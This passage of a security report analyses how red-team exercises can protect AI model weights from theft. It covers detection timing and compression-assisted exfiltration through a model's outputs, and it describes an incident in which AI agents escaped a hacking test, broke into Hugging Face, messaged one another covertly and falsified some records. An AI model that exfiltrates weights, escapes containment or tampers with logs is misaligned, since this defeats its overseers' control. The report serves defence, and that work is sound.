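These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper gave a rate of 15 to 20 per cent, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* contrasted with RAND's 6 per cent. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, reported two mistakes. One was relying on a "duplicate" label in the Chrome records that also covered repeat reports by the same person and reports generated by Google's testing software. The correction lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points.

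The corrected rates are probably still too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public, so few later discoveries are counted, and criminals do not report the flaws they find. The records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. However, Herr and colleagues could not be sure that all the duplicates were independent, because researchers watch one another's work and search where others have succeeded.

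The two studies' results differ because they cover different kinds of flaw. A skilled team had found the BUSBY flaws and turned them into working exploits, while vendors receive reports of all kinds of flaw. Figures that the bug bounty firm Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues also suggest that more people find the less severe flaws. Bugcrowd received duplicate reports for 16.9 per cent of flaws in its most severe class, but for 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two classes.

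For weight theft, this suggests that testers will find many of the weaknesses an ordinary criminal would use, but few of those a leading intelligence service keeps in reserve. Neither study looked at weak passwords, wrongly set permissions or careless employees. Testers and criminals are probably even more likely to find the same weaknesses there, because exploiting them takes little skill. Ablon and Bogart noted that most attacks rely on flaws that are already public, which a competent tester can look up.

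Both sets of data end by 2017, and the overlap may have changed since. Herr and colleagues pointed out that when a search tool is widely available, malicious groups are more likely to use it too. If attackers and defenders now search code with similar AI models, they may find the same flaws more often. That would make each repair more valuable and more urgent.

### Whether companies fix what testers find

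Testers have broken into many weapons that the US military was still developing. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, read security test reports from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine major weapons programmes for *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The testers, often using simple tools, routinely found weaknesses that could have stopped a weapon from doing its job. Some weapons still had their default passwords, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Pentagon Weapons Full of Cyber Holes* (2018).

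24/7 Wall St. recounts GAO's example of a test report in which only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier test had been corrected. If a company fixed only one finding in 20, *e* would be 0.05 even if its testers found every weakness. With 12 new weaknesses a year and yearly tests, the long-run average would then be 234 open weaknesses instead of 18, although reaching that level would take decades.

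One test report cannot establish a typical repair rate. GAO chose its nine programmes to cover a range of weapons and warned that the results do not generalise to other programmes. It also noted that the military may fix a weakness before a weapon enters service. But its interviews suggest why some weaknesses go unfixed. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. An AI company's managers could make the same objection to an exercise that began with an employee's password, even though a dishonest employee would already have one.

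British banks are a better comparison in one respect, because their supervisors follow up on repairs. In 2024 the regulators still reported "continued gaps" in the basic defences of firms that had gone through CBEST tests, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*. The regulators' 2025 findings "continue to highlight gaps", according to American Banker, which names weak patching and weak control of user identities among the problems.

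Repeated findings across an industry do not prove that banks ignore their test results. CBEST has no fixed interval, so the firms tested in one year may differ from those tested the year before. Patching also never ends, because vendors keep publishing new patches. A firm could fix every finding from its last test and have a new set by the next, as the formula predicts when *L* is large. To show whether firms are ignoring old findings or fixing them and acquiring new ones, regulators would have to publish how many of a firm's earlier findings were still open at its next test. GAO's example is small but useful because it gives this information.

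If testers find a flaw in a product that the company bought, only the vendor can correct the code, and the company must isolate the product or stop using it until the vendor does. Ablon and Bogart call flaws in products that vendors no longer maintain "immortal". Even when a patch exists, it only helps those who install it. Ablon and Bogart cite the Conficker worm, which still infected nearly a million machines six years after a patch was available.

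Fixing flaws quickly also matters. In the data that Herr and colleagues collected, more than 60 per cent of the second reports on Chrome and Android flaws arrived within about a month of the first. The real share may be lower, because the data leave out most rediscoveries made after a patch. Even so, taking as long over repairs as the EU rules allow seems risky.

Companies usually fix the most severe findings first, which makes sense against most attackers. But Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence service probably has the engineers to combine several minor flaws into a working attack, whereas a less capable group may have to wait for a single flaw that gives immediate access. A company that leaves all its minor findings open may therefore stop criminals but do little to hinder a state. Fixing even some of the minor flaws can help, because an attack that depends on three flaws fails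 if the company fixes any one of them and the attacker cannot replace it.

### What the attacker does after a repair

The low overlap in the RAND study has two possible explanations. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one. An attacker who loses one flaw can then usually find another, so each repair gives only what Ablon and Bogart call "modest" protection. Or flaws may be so scarce and hard to find that an attacker who loses one has trouble replacing it, which makes each repair more valuable. Both explanations can be true, for different products. Experts cited in the study disagree about which is more common. Schneier considers flaws plentiful, while the security researcher Dan Geer considers them scarce enough for the American government to buy up most of those on sale.

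The study's findings on the time and money needed to get an exploit favour the attacker. Once BUSBY's researchers had found a flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit, and they finished 71 per cent of their exploits within a month. Finding the flaw generally took longer. Even so, Ablon and Bogart concluded that a serious attacker can obtain an affordable zero-day for almost any target. They also advised exploit users that a few spares for each product may be enough. Fixing a flaw delays an attacker with spares by days, but it might delay a criminal group that has to start again by months, and the group may prefer an easier victim.

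A company can make it harder for attackers to replace a fixed flaw by looking for related flaws whenever testers find one. Many researchers told Ablon and Bogart that where there is one flaw there are usually others, and that a public discovery leads many people to search the same code. After an exercise, the company's engineers can do that search before others do. If testers found one server with a default password, the engineers should check every other server for the same fault, so that one finding may close several routes.

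Fixing a step that many routes share is better still. In the ten-route example, suppose testers show that they could copy the weights out without hindrance. The company responds with a strict limit on outgoing data, which halves the attacker's chance on every route from 10 per cent to 5. The chance of theft falls from 65 per cent to 40 per cent, with all ten routes still open. That is a larger drop than the company achieved by closing four routes, and doing both would bring the chance down to 26 per cent. Ablon and Bogart similarly suggest that defenders assume an intruder will get in and design their systems to contain the damage. The limit then becomes an obvious target. If an ordinary administrator can switch it off, a thief with that administrator's password can defeat it on every route at once, so the next exercise should include an attempt to switch it off this way.

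## How exercises train defenders to notice and stop a theft

A company that has overlooked a route to its weights can still stop a thief who uses it, because copying the weights out takes time. An exercise measures how long defenders take to notice and expel an intruder, and it gives them practice that may shorten that time. Defenders get little practice from real attempts to steal the weights, because these are either rare or undetected.

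### The race between copying and detection

Let *S* be the size of the file, *k* the factor by which the thief compresses it, and *r* the fastest rate at which data can leave without setting off an immediate alarm. The transfer then takes

*t* = *S* / (*k* × *r*)

Transferring two terabytes at 1 megabyte a second takes about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the file sixteenfold, to 125 gigabytes, the transfer takes about 1.4 days.

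Suppose defenders need *D* days on average to notice a transfer, and are equally likely to notice it on any day. The chance that they notice a transfer lasting *t* days before it ends is 1 − exp(−*t*/*D*). The table gives this chance for a slow team and a fast one. All its figures are illustrative.

| Transfer | Time needed | Chance of detection if *D* is 30 days | Chance of detection if *D* is 5 days |
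|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes at 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 54% | 99% |
| Compressed sixteenfold, same rate | 1.4 days | 5% | 25% |
| Compressed sixteenfold, a tenth of the rate | 14 days | 38% | 94% |

With faster detection, the company almost certainly catches a thief who sends the full file, but a thief who compresses it still has a 75 per cent chance of success. Training defenders therefore helps most if the company also limits how fast data can leave, as in the bottom row.

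Defenders must stop the transfer as well as notice it. If the company takes a day to cut the connection, it must notice the transfer at least a day before it ends. For the compressed file at the full rate, that delay lowers a five-day team's chance of stopping the transfer in time from 25 per cent to 9 per cent. An exercise should therefore record both when the defenders first noticed the testers and when they locked them out.

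Assuming a constant detection rate overstates the defenders' chances. If their tools can't detect a certain kind of traffic, they won't notice it however long it continues. A team whose tools miss a third of possible transfers can catch at most two thirds of them, however quickly it notices the rest. Exercises help find these gaps because the testers know exactly what they sent and when.

A thief can also choose how fast to send the data. If doubling the speed doubles the daily chance of detection, speed doesn't change the total risk, because the transfer takes half as long. The risk then depends only on how much data the thief sends, which is another reason to compress it.

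### How far a thief can shrink the file

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how far large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, can be compressed. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, typically by a factor of up to four. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to work well and run fast. A thief can compress a model further, accept the added damage, and repair it later by retraining the stolen model.

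The researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. The paper describes this as sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. They then retrained the model on about 0.01 per cent as much data as its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The same retraining applied to random weights gave a score of 25.6 per cent, about what random guessing would give, so the compressed weights had kept most of the model's knowledge.

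A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, which erased nearly half its advantage over guessing. However, it received only a twentieth as much retraining, and a thief who stole a leading model would presumably retrain it more. At 3 bits per weight, roughly fivefold compression, it scored 65.5 per cent.

Brown and colleagues also raise the possibility of 160-fold compression, because Llama-3-70B's weights stayed numerically close to the originals when compressed to 0.1 bits each. They did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. They found that larger models in the same family compressed with less numerical error, so leading models may shrink further than the small ones. Companies can sensibly plan for 16-fold compression, but the evidence for anything near 160-fold is weak.

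The researchers modelled how compression affects the chance of theft. In their scenario, an attacker already controls a server that answers customers' questions, and disguises pieces of the weights as ordinary answers to accounts that the attacker owns. The target model is 3.6 terabytes, about the size that outsiders attribute to GPT-4. The attacker finishes a transfer of *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of detection on any one day. The researchers set *p* at 0.1 per cent, assuming that attackers would take care to keep it low.

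If the service sends only text, transferring the uncompressed file takes 6,000 days and succeeds about 0.2 per cent of the time, even at the upper end of the paper's assumptions about the attacker's accounts. Compressing the file thirty-twofold cuts the transfer to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83 per cent. Services that also send pictures or speech give the attacker far more data in which to hide the file.

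If defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing a theft each day, they take almost three years on average to notice it. The last column below is based on a daily chance of one in 30 instead, which gives an average of 30 days.

| What the service sends each customer daily | Time to send the file after 32-fold compression | Chance of success at 0.1% detection a day | Chance of success at 1 in 30 a day |
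|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 188 days | 83% | 0.2% |
| Text and one picture | 3.7 days | 99.6% | 88% |
| Text, one picture and 30 minutes of speech | 4.5 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

Practice might help a company detect theft from a text service quickly enough to cancel out the advantage that compression gives the thief. Detecting theft that quickly makes almost no difference for a service that sends speech, so the company has to slow the transfer some other way.

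Brown and colleagues tried to make the weights harder to compress, but this made theft only 3 to 10 per cent harder. They also considered changing the weights continually without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. They could easily undo these changes for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

They preferred a hidden watermark that records when and where the company held a particular copy. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. It cannot stop a theft, though it could reveal an unnoticed one if the stolen model later came to light.

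### Limits on outgoing data

Brown and colleagues consider a strict limit on outgoing data to be one of the simplest and most effective defences, although they did not test one. The limit cannot be lower than the traffic that customers need. RAND similarly notes that most commercial models have to be available online, which restricts how far a company can isolate them.

Under the paper's assumptions, a hundred million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 3 terabytes in total. The stolen model in its example is 3.6 terabytes. If the service capped its total output at exactly the level of legitimate traffic, a thief able to use the whole allowance could take the full model in a little more than a day.

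A separate limit on each group of servers that holds a copy of the weights works much better. If 1,000 groups shared the traffic equally, each would need to send only 3 gigabytes a day. A thief in control of one group would need 1,200 days to extract the full file, or 75 days after sixteenfold compression. For services that create pictures or speech, Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers, with a slow link to the servers that produce the larger files, so that a thief would have to get the weights through the slow link first.

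The main drawback of a limit is that it obstructs legitimate work. Engineers who open a new data centre have to copy the whole model there, and customer demand can rise suddenly. The company must either set the limit higher than it normally needs or allow exceptions, and a thief can exploit either. But RAND observes that most people who work with weights do not need to read them in full, so a company may be able to keep the exceptions few.

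The exfiltration tests on the SL4 list can also check whether the limit works. On each connection, including those for backups and maintenance, testers send dummy data slowly at first and speed up until the limit blocks them or a defender reacts, which gives the company a measured value for *r*. They can also leave a slow transfer running for weeks to see whether anybody notices. At 1 megabyte a second, testers would send 259 gigabytes in three days, more than twice the compressed file in the first example. The company should treat that as a successful theft even though it is far short of 2 terabytes.

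### How long CISA's testers went unnoticed

The US government has published detailed accounts of how defenders performed in red-team exercises. In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) imitated a foreign state and attacked a large federal agency without warning its defenders. The agency's security centre had still not identified the attack when CISA disclosed it five months later, according to SecurityWeek. CISA then worked openly with the defenders for about three months.

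If the agency had taken 30 days on average to notice an intruder, with the same chance of doing so each day, the testers would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden for five months. So either its average was far longer or its tools could not detect these intruders at all. After reaching their first goals, the testers tried to attract attention by using a wider range of tools, many of them less sophisticated. They also left the system's logs intact, which a real intruder might not do.

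A fault in one of the testers' tools accidentally came close to simulating a large theft. The tool sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic across the network in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. If all of that traffic had been outgoing data, a thief sending the same amount each day could have copied the compressed 125-gigabyte file in 16 days.

CISA blamed poor collection and analysis of logs, slow bureaucracy, and separate teams that did not work together well. The agency also relied on lists of known malicious tools and addresses, so it missed an attacker who used different ones. CISA promptly told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server it had used to get in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. It also did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers, which held evidence of the break-in.

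During the joint phase, CISA proposed alarms based on unusual behaviour, showed staff why their existing alarms had failed, and evaluated the agency's improvements. It also told staff which suspicious events its own testers had caused. This help should shorten *D*, but only another unannounced attack can measure by how much. The testers should use different tools in that attack, because defenders who had only learned to recognise the old ones would otherwise look much better prepared than they were.

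CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of about three months at an American critical infrastructure organisation. The testers got in through a backdoor left over from an earlier security assessment. They reached several internal servers within a week, and one of the central servers that control Windows accounts in about two weeks. The defenders found much of this activity only after CISA had formally reported the weakness, so the test gives little evidence of how long they would have taken unaided.

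It is more informative about the time between noticing an intruder and expelling one. The defenders declared an incident a week after they began to respond. Over several weeks they removed the testers from all but four machines. This delayed the testers, but they still reached some of the sensitive systems they were after. Eventually the organisers told the defenders to watch without intervening so that the exercise could continue. In the earlier example, a thief with a compressed copy would have finished the theft before the organisation had declared an incident.

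One alarm worked without relying on known tools. The defenders noticed that somebody was using a powerful access key at unusual times and for unusually long periods, and traced this to a compromised management server. The same method could protect weights, because activity on a server that does little except handle customer requests is fairly regular.

These are only two organisations, and neither guards model weights. An AI company with a specialist security team may well notice intruders sooner. But CISA says it rarely finds defenders who can quickly and effectively secure and monitor the system that controls Windows accounts.

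### An unplanned test at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI accidentally tested its own defences while measuring how well its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) could hack. It had switched off some safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet. Some escaped and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, between 11 and 13 July. They were trying to cheat on the test, not steal OpenAI's weights, but the company's defenders still had to notice intruders inside their network.

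OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events in August. It gives these intervals:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first write an unexpected file to an internal service, 20 April | Monitoring tool raises an alert, 27 June | 68 days |
| Agents gain administrator control of that service, 26 June | Staff open a security incident, 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents reach the internet again after repairs, 8 July | Alert that leads OpenAI to the cause, 19 July | 11 days |
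| Break-in at Hugging Face begins, 11 July | The same alert | 8 days |
| That alert | Staff begin to stop the test | 5½ hours |

Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, staff traced the alert to the hacking test, but the people on call decided to let the test continue. Even after the incident of 5 July, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand why the messages between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several warnings.

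OpenAI had the information and did not act on it, so better sensors would not have solved this part of the problem. Exercises can train people to pass on such warnings and to decide when to stop work. The replay after a red-team attack can cover who received each warning and why they did not pass it on. In a tabletop exercise that starts from the alert of 27 June, the staff on call could work out what they would need to know before halting the test.

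OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents were on the internet again, and they later exploited other flaws in the same service. If testers had tried to break out before the restart, they might have found that the repairs were not enough.

METR, which evaluates AI models, also investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. It confirms that an outage on 4 July led to the investigation the next day and that OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of 7 July, did not check OpenAI's own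 report, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

METR found that an agent had falsified some of its own actions in about 7 per cent of the agents' records it examined, though only in small trials. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different records. Either way, an exercise should test whether an intruder can alter the logs, because defenders who rely on false logs will take longer to notice a theft.

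Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, about two days after the break-in began and six days before OpenAI's alert. By then the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Two days would have been enough to send the compressed weights in the illustrative example.

OpenAI's intervals may not indicate how quickly it would notice a theft of its weights. It could notice a theft sooner, since it may watch its weight storage more closely than the research environment where the agents worked. It could also take longer. Staff opened the incident on 5 July because so many agents had used the internal service at once that it failed, and a careful thief would try to avoid causing such an outage.

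OpenAI has since added a system that monitors the agents' written reasoning. It believes this system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it made that judgement already knowing the details of the attack. The system monitors only OpenAI's own models, so it would not help against a human thief or an attacker using somebody else's AI.

Other changes would help against any intruder. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and adding alarms for unusually large transfers. It is also planting decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, and using automated probes to check that its controls work. When the new monitoring raises one of its most serious alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

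A faster response helps because an intruder can do a lot of damage after the first alert. On 19 July, in the 5½ hours before staff began to stop the test, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. But the time to notice matters more for stopping the theft of a compressed file. With a *D* of five days, cutting the response time from 5½ hours to 30 minutes raises the chance of stopping the 1.4-day transfer only from 22 to 25 per cent. If practice also cut *D* to one day, the chance would rise to 76 per cent.

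## Which attackers an exercise can and cannot imitate

An exercise can expose routes and train defenders only for attacks that testers can carry out. Testers need permission, usually have only a few months, and may not hurt or threaten anyone, while an intelligence service without those limits can spend years and a great deal of money on one target.

The table grades how far a lawful exercise can test each of RAND's nine categories of attack. The grades are this report's own, not RAND's. "Fully" means testers can do nearly everything a real attacker would, and "in part" means they can try some of the methods. "Hardly at all" means they mostly have to assume the attack has worked and start from there.

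| Category of attack | How far an exercise can test it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | In part | Testers can use known flaws and perhaps a few zero-days, but they lack a state's stock of them |
| Compromising existing credentials | Fully | Testers can trick staff, guess passwords and look for exposed ones, though employees' private accounts are off limits |
| Undermining the access control system | In part | Testers can attack the company's own code and settings, but are unlikely to find a backdoor hidden in a standard product |
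| Bypassing the main security system | Fully | Forgotten copies and wrong settings are on the company's own systems, and finding them takes time more than rare skill |
| AI-specific attacks | In part | Testers can search machine-learning software for flaws, but experts are unsure what is possible |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | In part | Testers can try to get data out of an isolated network, but they can't tap a telephone company's cables |
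| Unauthorised physical access | In part | Testers can talk their way in and plant devices, but they can't use weapons or burgle employees' homes |
| Supply chain attacks | Hardly at all | The company can't authorise an attack on its suppliers |
| Human intelligence | Hardly at all | Testers can stage a bribe, but they can't blackmail anyone |

The untestable categories limit what exercises can achieve because, as RAND points out, strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. To use invented figures, suppose a criminal gang has a 30 per cent chance of stealing the weights by routes that testers can try and a 2 per cent chance by routes that they can't, or about 31 per cent overall. If exercises led the company to close every testable route, the gang's chance would fall to 2 per cent, which removes about 94 per cent of the risk. If a state had a 60 per cent chance by each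 kind of route, or 84 per cent overall, the same repairs would lower its chance to 60 per cent, which removes about 29 per cent of the risk.

### Insiders, staged bribes and break-ins

The simplest insider test is to ask a trusted employee to try to take the dummy file. It shows what someone in that job could do, but not whether they would want to steal. It also shows whether the monitoring would detect an attempt and whether a rule that two people must approve a transfer works in practice.

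The test also leaves out the warning signs that can precede an insider crime. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for companies that face the most capable states, reprints guidance on these signs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, some insider crimes often follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. A loyal volunteer shows none of these signs, so the test can't show whether managers would notice them.

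The law limits how closely a company may watch for such signs. NIST warns that using personnel records for this purpose could raise significant privacy concerns and advises companies to involve their lawyers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring companies want. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California.

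In an employee integrity test, a tester might pose as a stranger who offers money for access, to see whether the employee reports the offer. RAND's list for SL4, the level meant to stop leading state-backed groups, includes occasional tests of this kind. They are a weak measure of honesty. If one of 50 people with access would take a bribe, a test of ten people chosen at random has only a one in five chance of including that person. Somebody who refuses a stranger's small offer may still accept a large one from a friend, or give in to a threat against a relative. The company can't stage such a threat, because doing so would be cruel and probably criminal.

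Integrity tests may do more good as a deterrent. If employees know that the company runs them, anyone who receives a real offer has to consider that it may be a trap. The tests can also damage trust between staff and management. Among the measures for SL4 and SL5, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and fake bribes seem likely to belong in that group. A company can limit the damage by announcing the policy in advance and responding to a failure to report with training.

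Physical entry is easier to test, because many real intrusions need little equipment. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, and attached devices that recorded what staff typed. It also mentions a $180 cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Testers can copy both methods, and they can set off an alarm and time the guards' response. The draft SL5 standard allows 5 minutes for a response where protected material is in the open and 15 minutes where it is locked away.

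Testers need permission from whoever controls the building, who may not be the client. In September 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the county had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An AI company that rents space in another firm's data centre needs that firm's consent to a test there. It also cannot authorise testers to enter its employees' homes, where a thief may find a work laptop.

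Exercises cannot imitate violence. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. A company can discuss such an event in a tabletop exercise, but it can't safely test how its guards would behave.

### What a state can do that testers cannot

RAND asked its experts to score each of the 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed with the method against an average technology company with only SL1 security. Eight methods scored 1, meaning probably infeasible, for every class up to OC3, but higher for OC4 or OC5. Testers who faithfully imitate a crime syndicate (OC3) will therefore not try any of the eight. The scores are rough averages, and the experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers.

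The gap between red teams and state attackers is clearest in their supply of zero-days. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so a well-funded red team could buy one or two. But RAND argues that an attacker with 50 is a different kind of threat from an attacker with two, because a large stock can defeat the monitoring software and several layers of defence in turn. States also have ways of getting zero-days that no tester has. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find a flaw to disclose it to the state before they tell the company whose product it affects. Once a state has paid to develop an exploit, using it against one more target costs little.

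An attacker who can wait for years has an advantage over a short exercise, because networks change and people make mistakes. Automated tests on classified American networks look for connections to the internet that should not exist, and one expert told RAND that about 300 unintended communications a year occurred on such networks. Most are presumably useless to a thief. If a useful one occurs once every two years on average, a 12-week exercise has an 11 per cent chance of coinciding with at least one, while an attacker who waits three years has a 78 per cent chance.

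A state can also own the supplier. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines it sold to other governments. A red team could have tested the guards, passwords and staff at a customer's embassy and still missed the fault in the machine.

Some attack methods are unknown to testers. By 1974 researchers at IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers, and the US National Security Agency already knew of it. The public learned of it only in the late 1980s, so no outside red team could have used it before then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

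### Giving testers what they lack

Companies can make up for part of this gap by giving testers a head start. An administrator's account can stand in for a bribed administrator, a zero-day or a supplier's backdoor, since each can put an attacker in the same position inside the network. A company can also plant harmless code in a software update and see whether anyone notices. Giving elite testers the design and code, as RAND wants, saves them months of research.

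Giving testers a capability works well when it is the only one they lack. For example, a company can give them an administrator's account, so no one has to bribe an employee to get one. If the testers still can't get the dummy file past the limit on outgoing data, a spy with the same account probably can't either.

But the company can only choose head starts for attacks that somebody has already thought of. And a rare mistake may not happen during the weeks of the test, even if the red team has the design documents.

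Letting testers start beyond a layer of defence works least well for imitating an attacker who has many advantages at once. If a company has four independent layers, an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of defeating each has a 0.01 per cent chance of defeating all four. If a large stock of zero-days raises the chance to 80 per cent per layer, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of defeating all four, and would have a 17 per cent chance of defeating eight. Testers can start beyond any one layer and attack the next, but if they start beyond every layer, they are certain to succeed and the company learns nothing from the exercise.

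### Whether any defence can stop a leading state

RAND's experts disagreed about what it takes to stop a leading state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough. If they are right, exercises are as useful against states as against criminals, because an elite team can test those measures, and its failure to reach the weights would be good evidence that a state would fail too.

RAND lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. At least one of them had probably tested its defences and was still breached.

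If the pessimists are right that no system can seriously hinder an OC5 operation, exercises would not reduce the chance of theft by one. A company that fears such an operation could then protect itself only by not building the model or not keeping it.

Even then, exercises could lower the total risk from states. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run standard OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful of operations. If a company can resist an OC4 operation, the state must decide whether to use one of its few OC5 operations on the weights. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the state uses an OC5 operation, which always succeeds, and that it otherwise tries an OC4 operation, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The total chance of theft is then 92 per cent. If exercises and repairs cut the OC4 success rate to 60 per cent, the total falls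 to 68 per cent.

This benefit shrinks as the model becomes more valuable. If the chance that the weights are a top priority is 80 per cent instead of 20, the same improvement lowers the total risk of theft only from 98 to 92 per cent.

An ordinary exercise can't settle the disagreement over whether weights are safe from states, because a state might succeed where the testers failed. An attempt by a friendly government's hackers would be better evidence, though they might not want to use their best tools on a test.

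Exercises could settle a narrower dispute among the same experts about limits on outgoing data. Some thought these limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Exfiltration tests can measure how well a limit works, and the company can count how often the limit blocks a legitimate transfer.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

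The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an OC5 attacker with several years to spend on the theft. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips.

The draft sets no red-team requirement of its own. This may only reflect its limited scope, since it expects companies to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well. The checks it does require mostly concern particular parts of the system:

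- The company runs exfiltration tests, as often as it decides is necessary.
- Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, it tests a sample to confirm, for example, that they reject unsigned software.
- It inspects critical hardware for tampering before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays.
- It tests and cryptographically signs all software before the software may run on machines with direct access to the weights.

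The company's own security chief or site manager certifies that the building meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They also doubt that private background checks are enough against a state and suggest companies may need government help.

The draft relies more on physical limits than on testing. The weights sit in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and hardware caps how fast data can leave each enclave. The draft does not specify how low the cap should be. For the compressed 125-gigabyte file in the earlier example, a cap of about 68 megabytes a day would make the transfer take five years.

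Ordinary testers can check such a cap even when the feared attacker is a leading state, because an attacker's skill does not make a capped connection carry more data. They can't show that data has no other way out of the enclave. The draft, for example, requires companies to make larger transfers on encrypted disks, and a thief could try to steal a disk and its key in transit.

### AI agents as testers

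AI agents can now do part of a red team's work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, spent two weeks using several leading models to attack a separate copy of its own research platform. The models began with an ordinary researcher's access, as a dishonest employee would. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the models found critical flaws nobody had noticed, which staff have since fixed.

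One model combined five steps to reach other researchers' data, for less than £150 in computing charges. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. Computing charges for the whole project were less than £1,000. At these prices, a company could test after every major change to its systems and catch new weaknesses within days.

Asking a model to read the source code took little preparation, but it produced so many exaggerated or mistaken warnings that it took more staff time than any other method. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the warnings. Cheaper testing therefore lowers the risk only if the company also has enough engineers to check the findings and make the repairs.

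In the same test, a basic commercial alarm system flagged nothing the autonomous agent did. A more advanced one flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take over credentials.

### AI agents as attackers

Criminals can use the same kind of agent. AISI measures how far agents get on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with weaknesses built in. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database, so the range is a fair small-scale analogue of weight theft.

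In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

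A range is an easier target than a defended company. The agent starts inside the network, and the designers have made sure a complete route exists. Nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5 per cent chance that a defender would notice and stop the attack, the agent would get through all of them unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time, and a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to about 12 per cent. A database is also much smaller than a leading model's weights, so the range does not test whether an agent could send out terabytes undetected.

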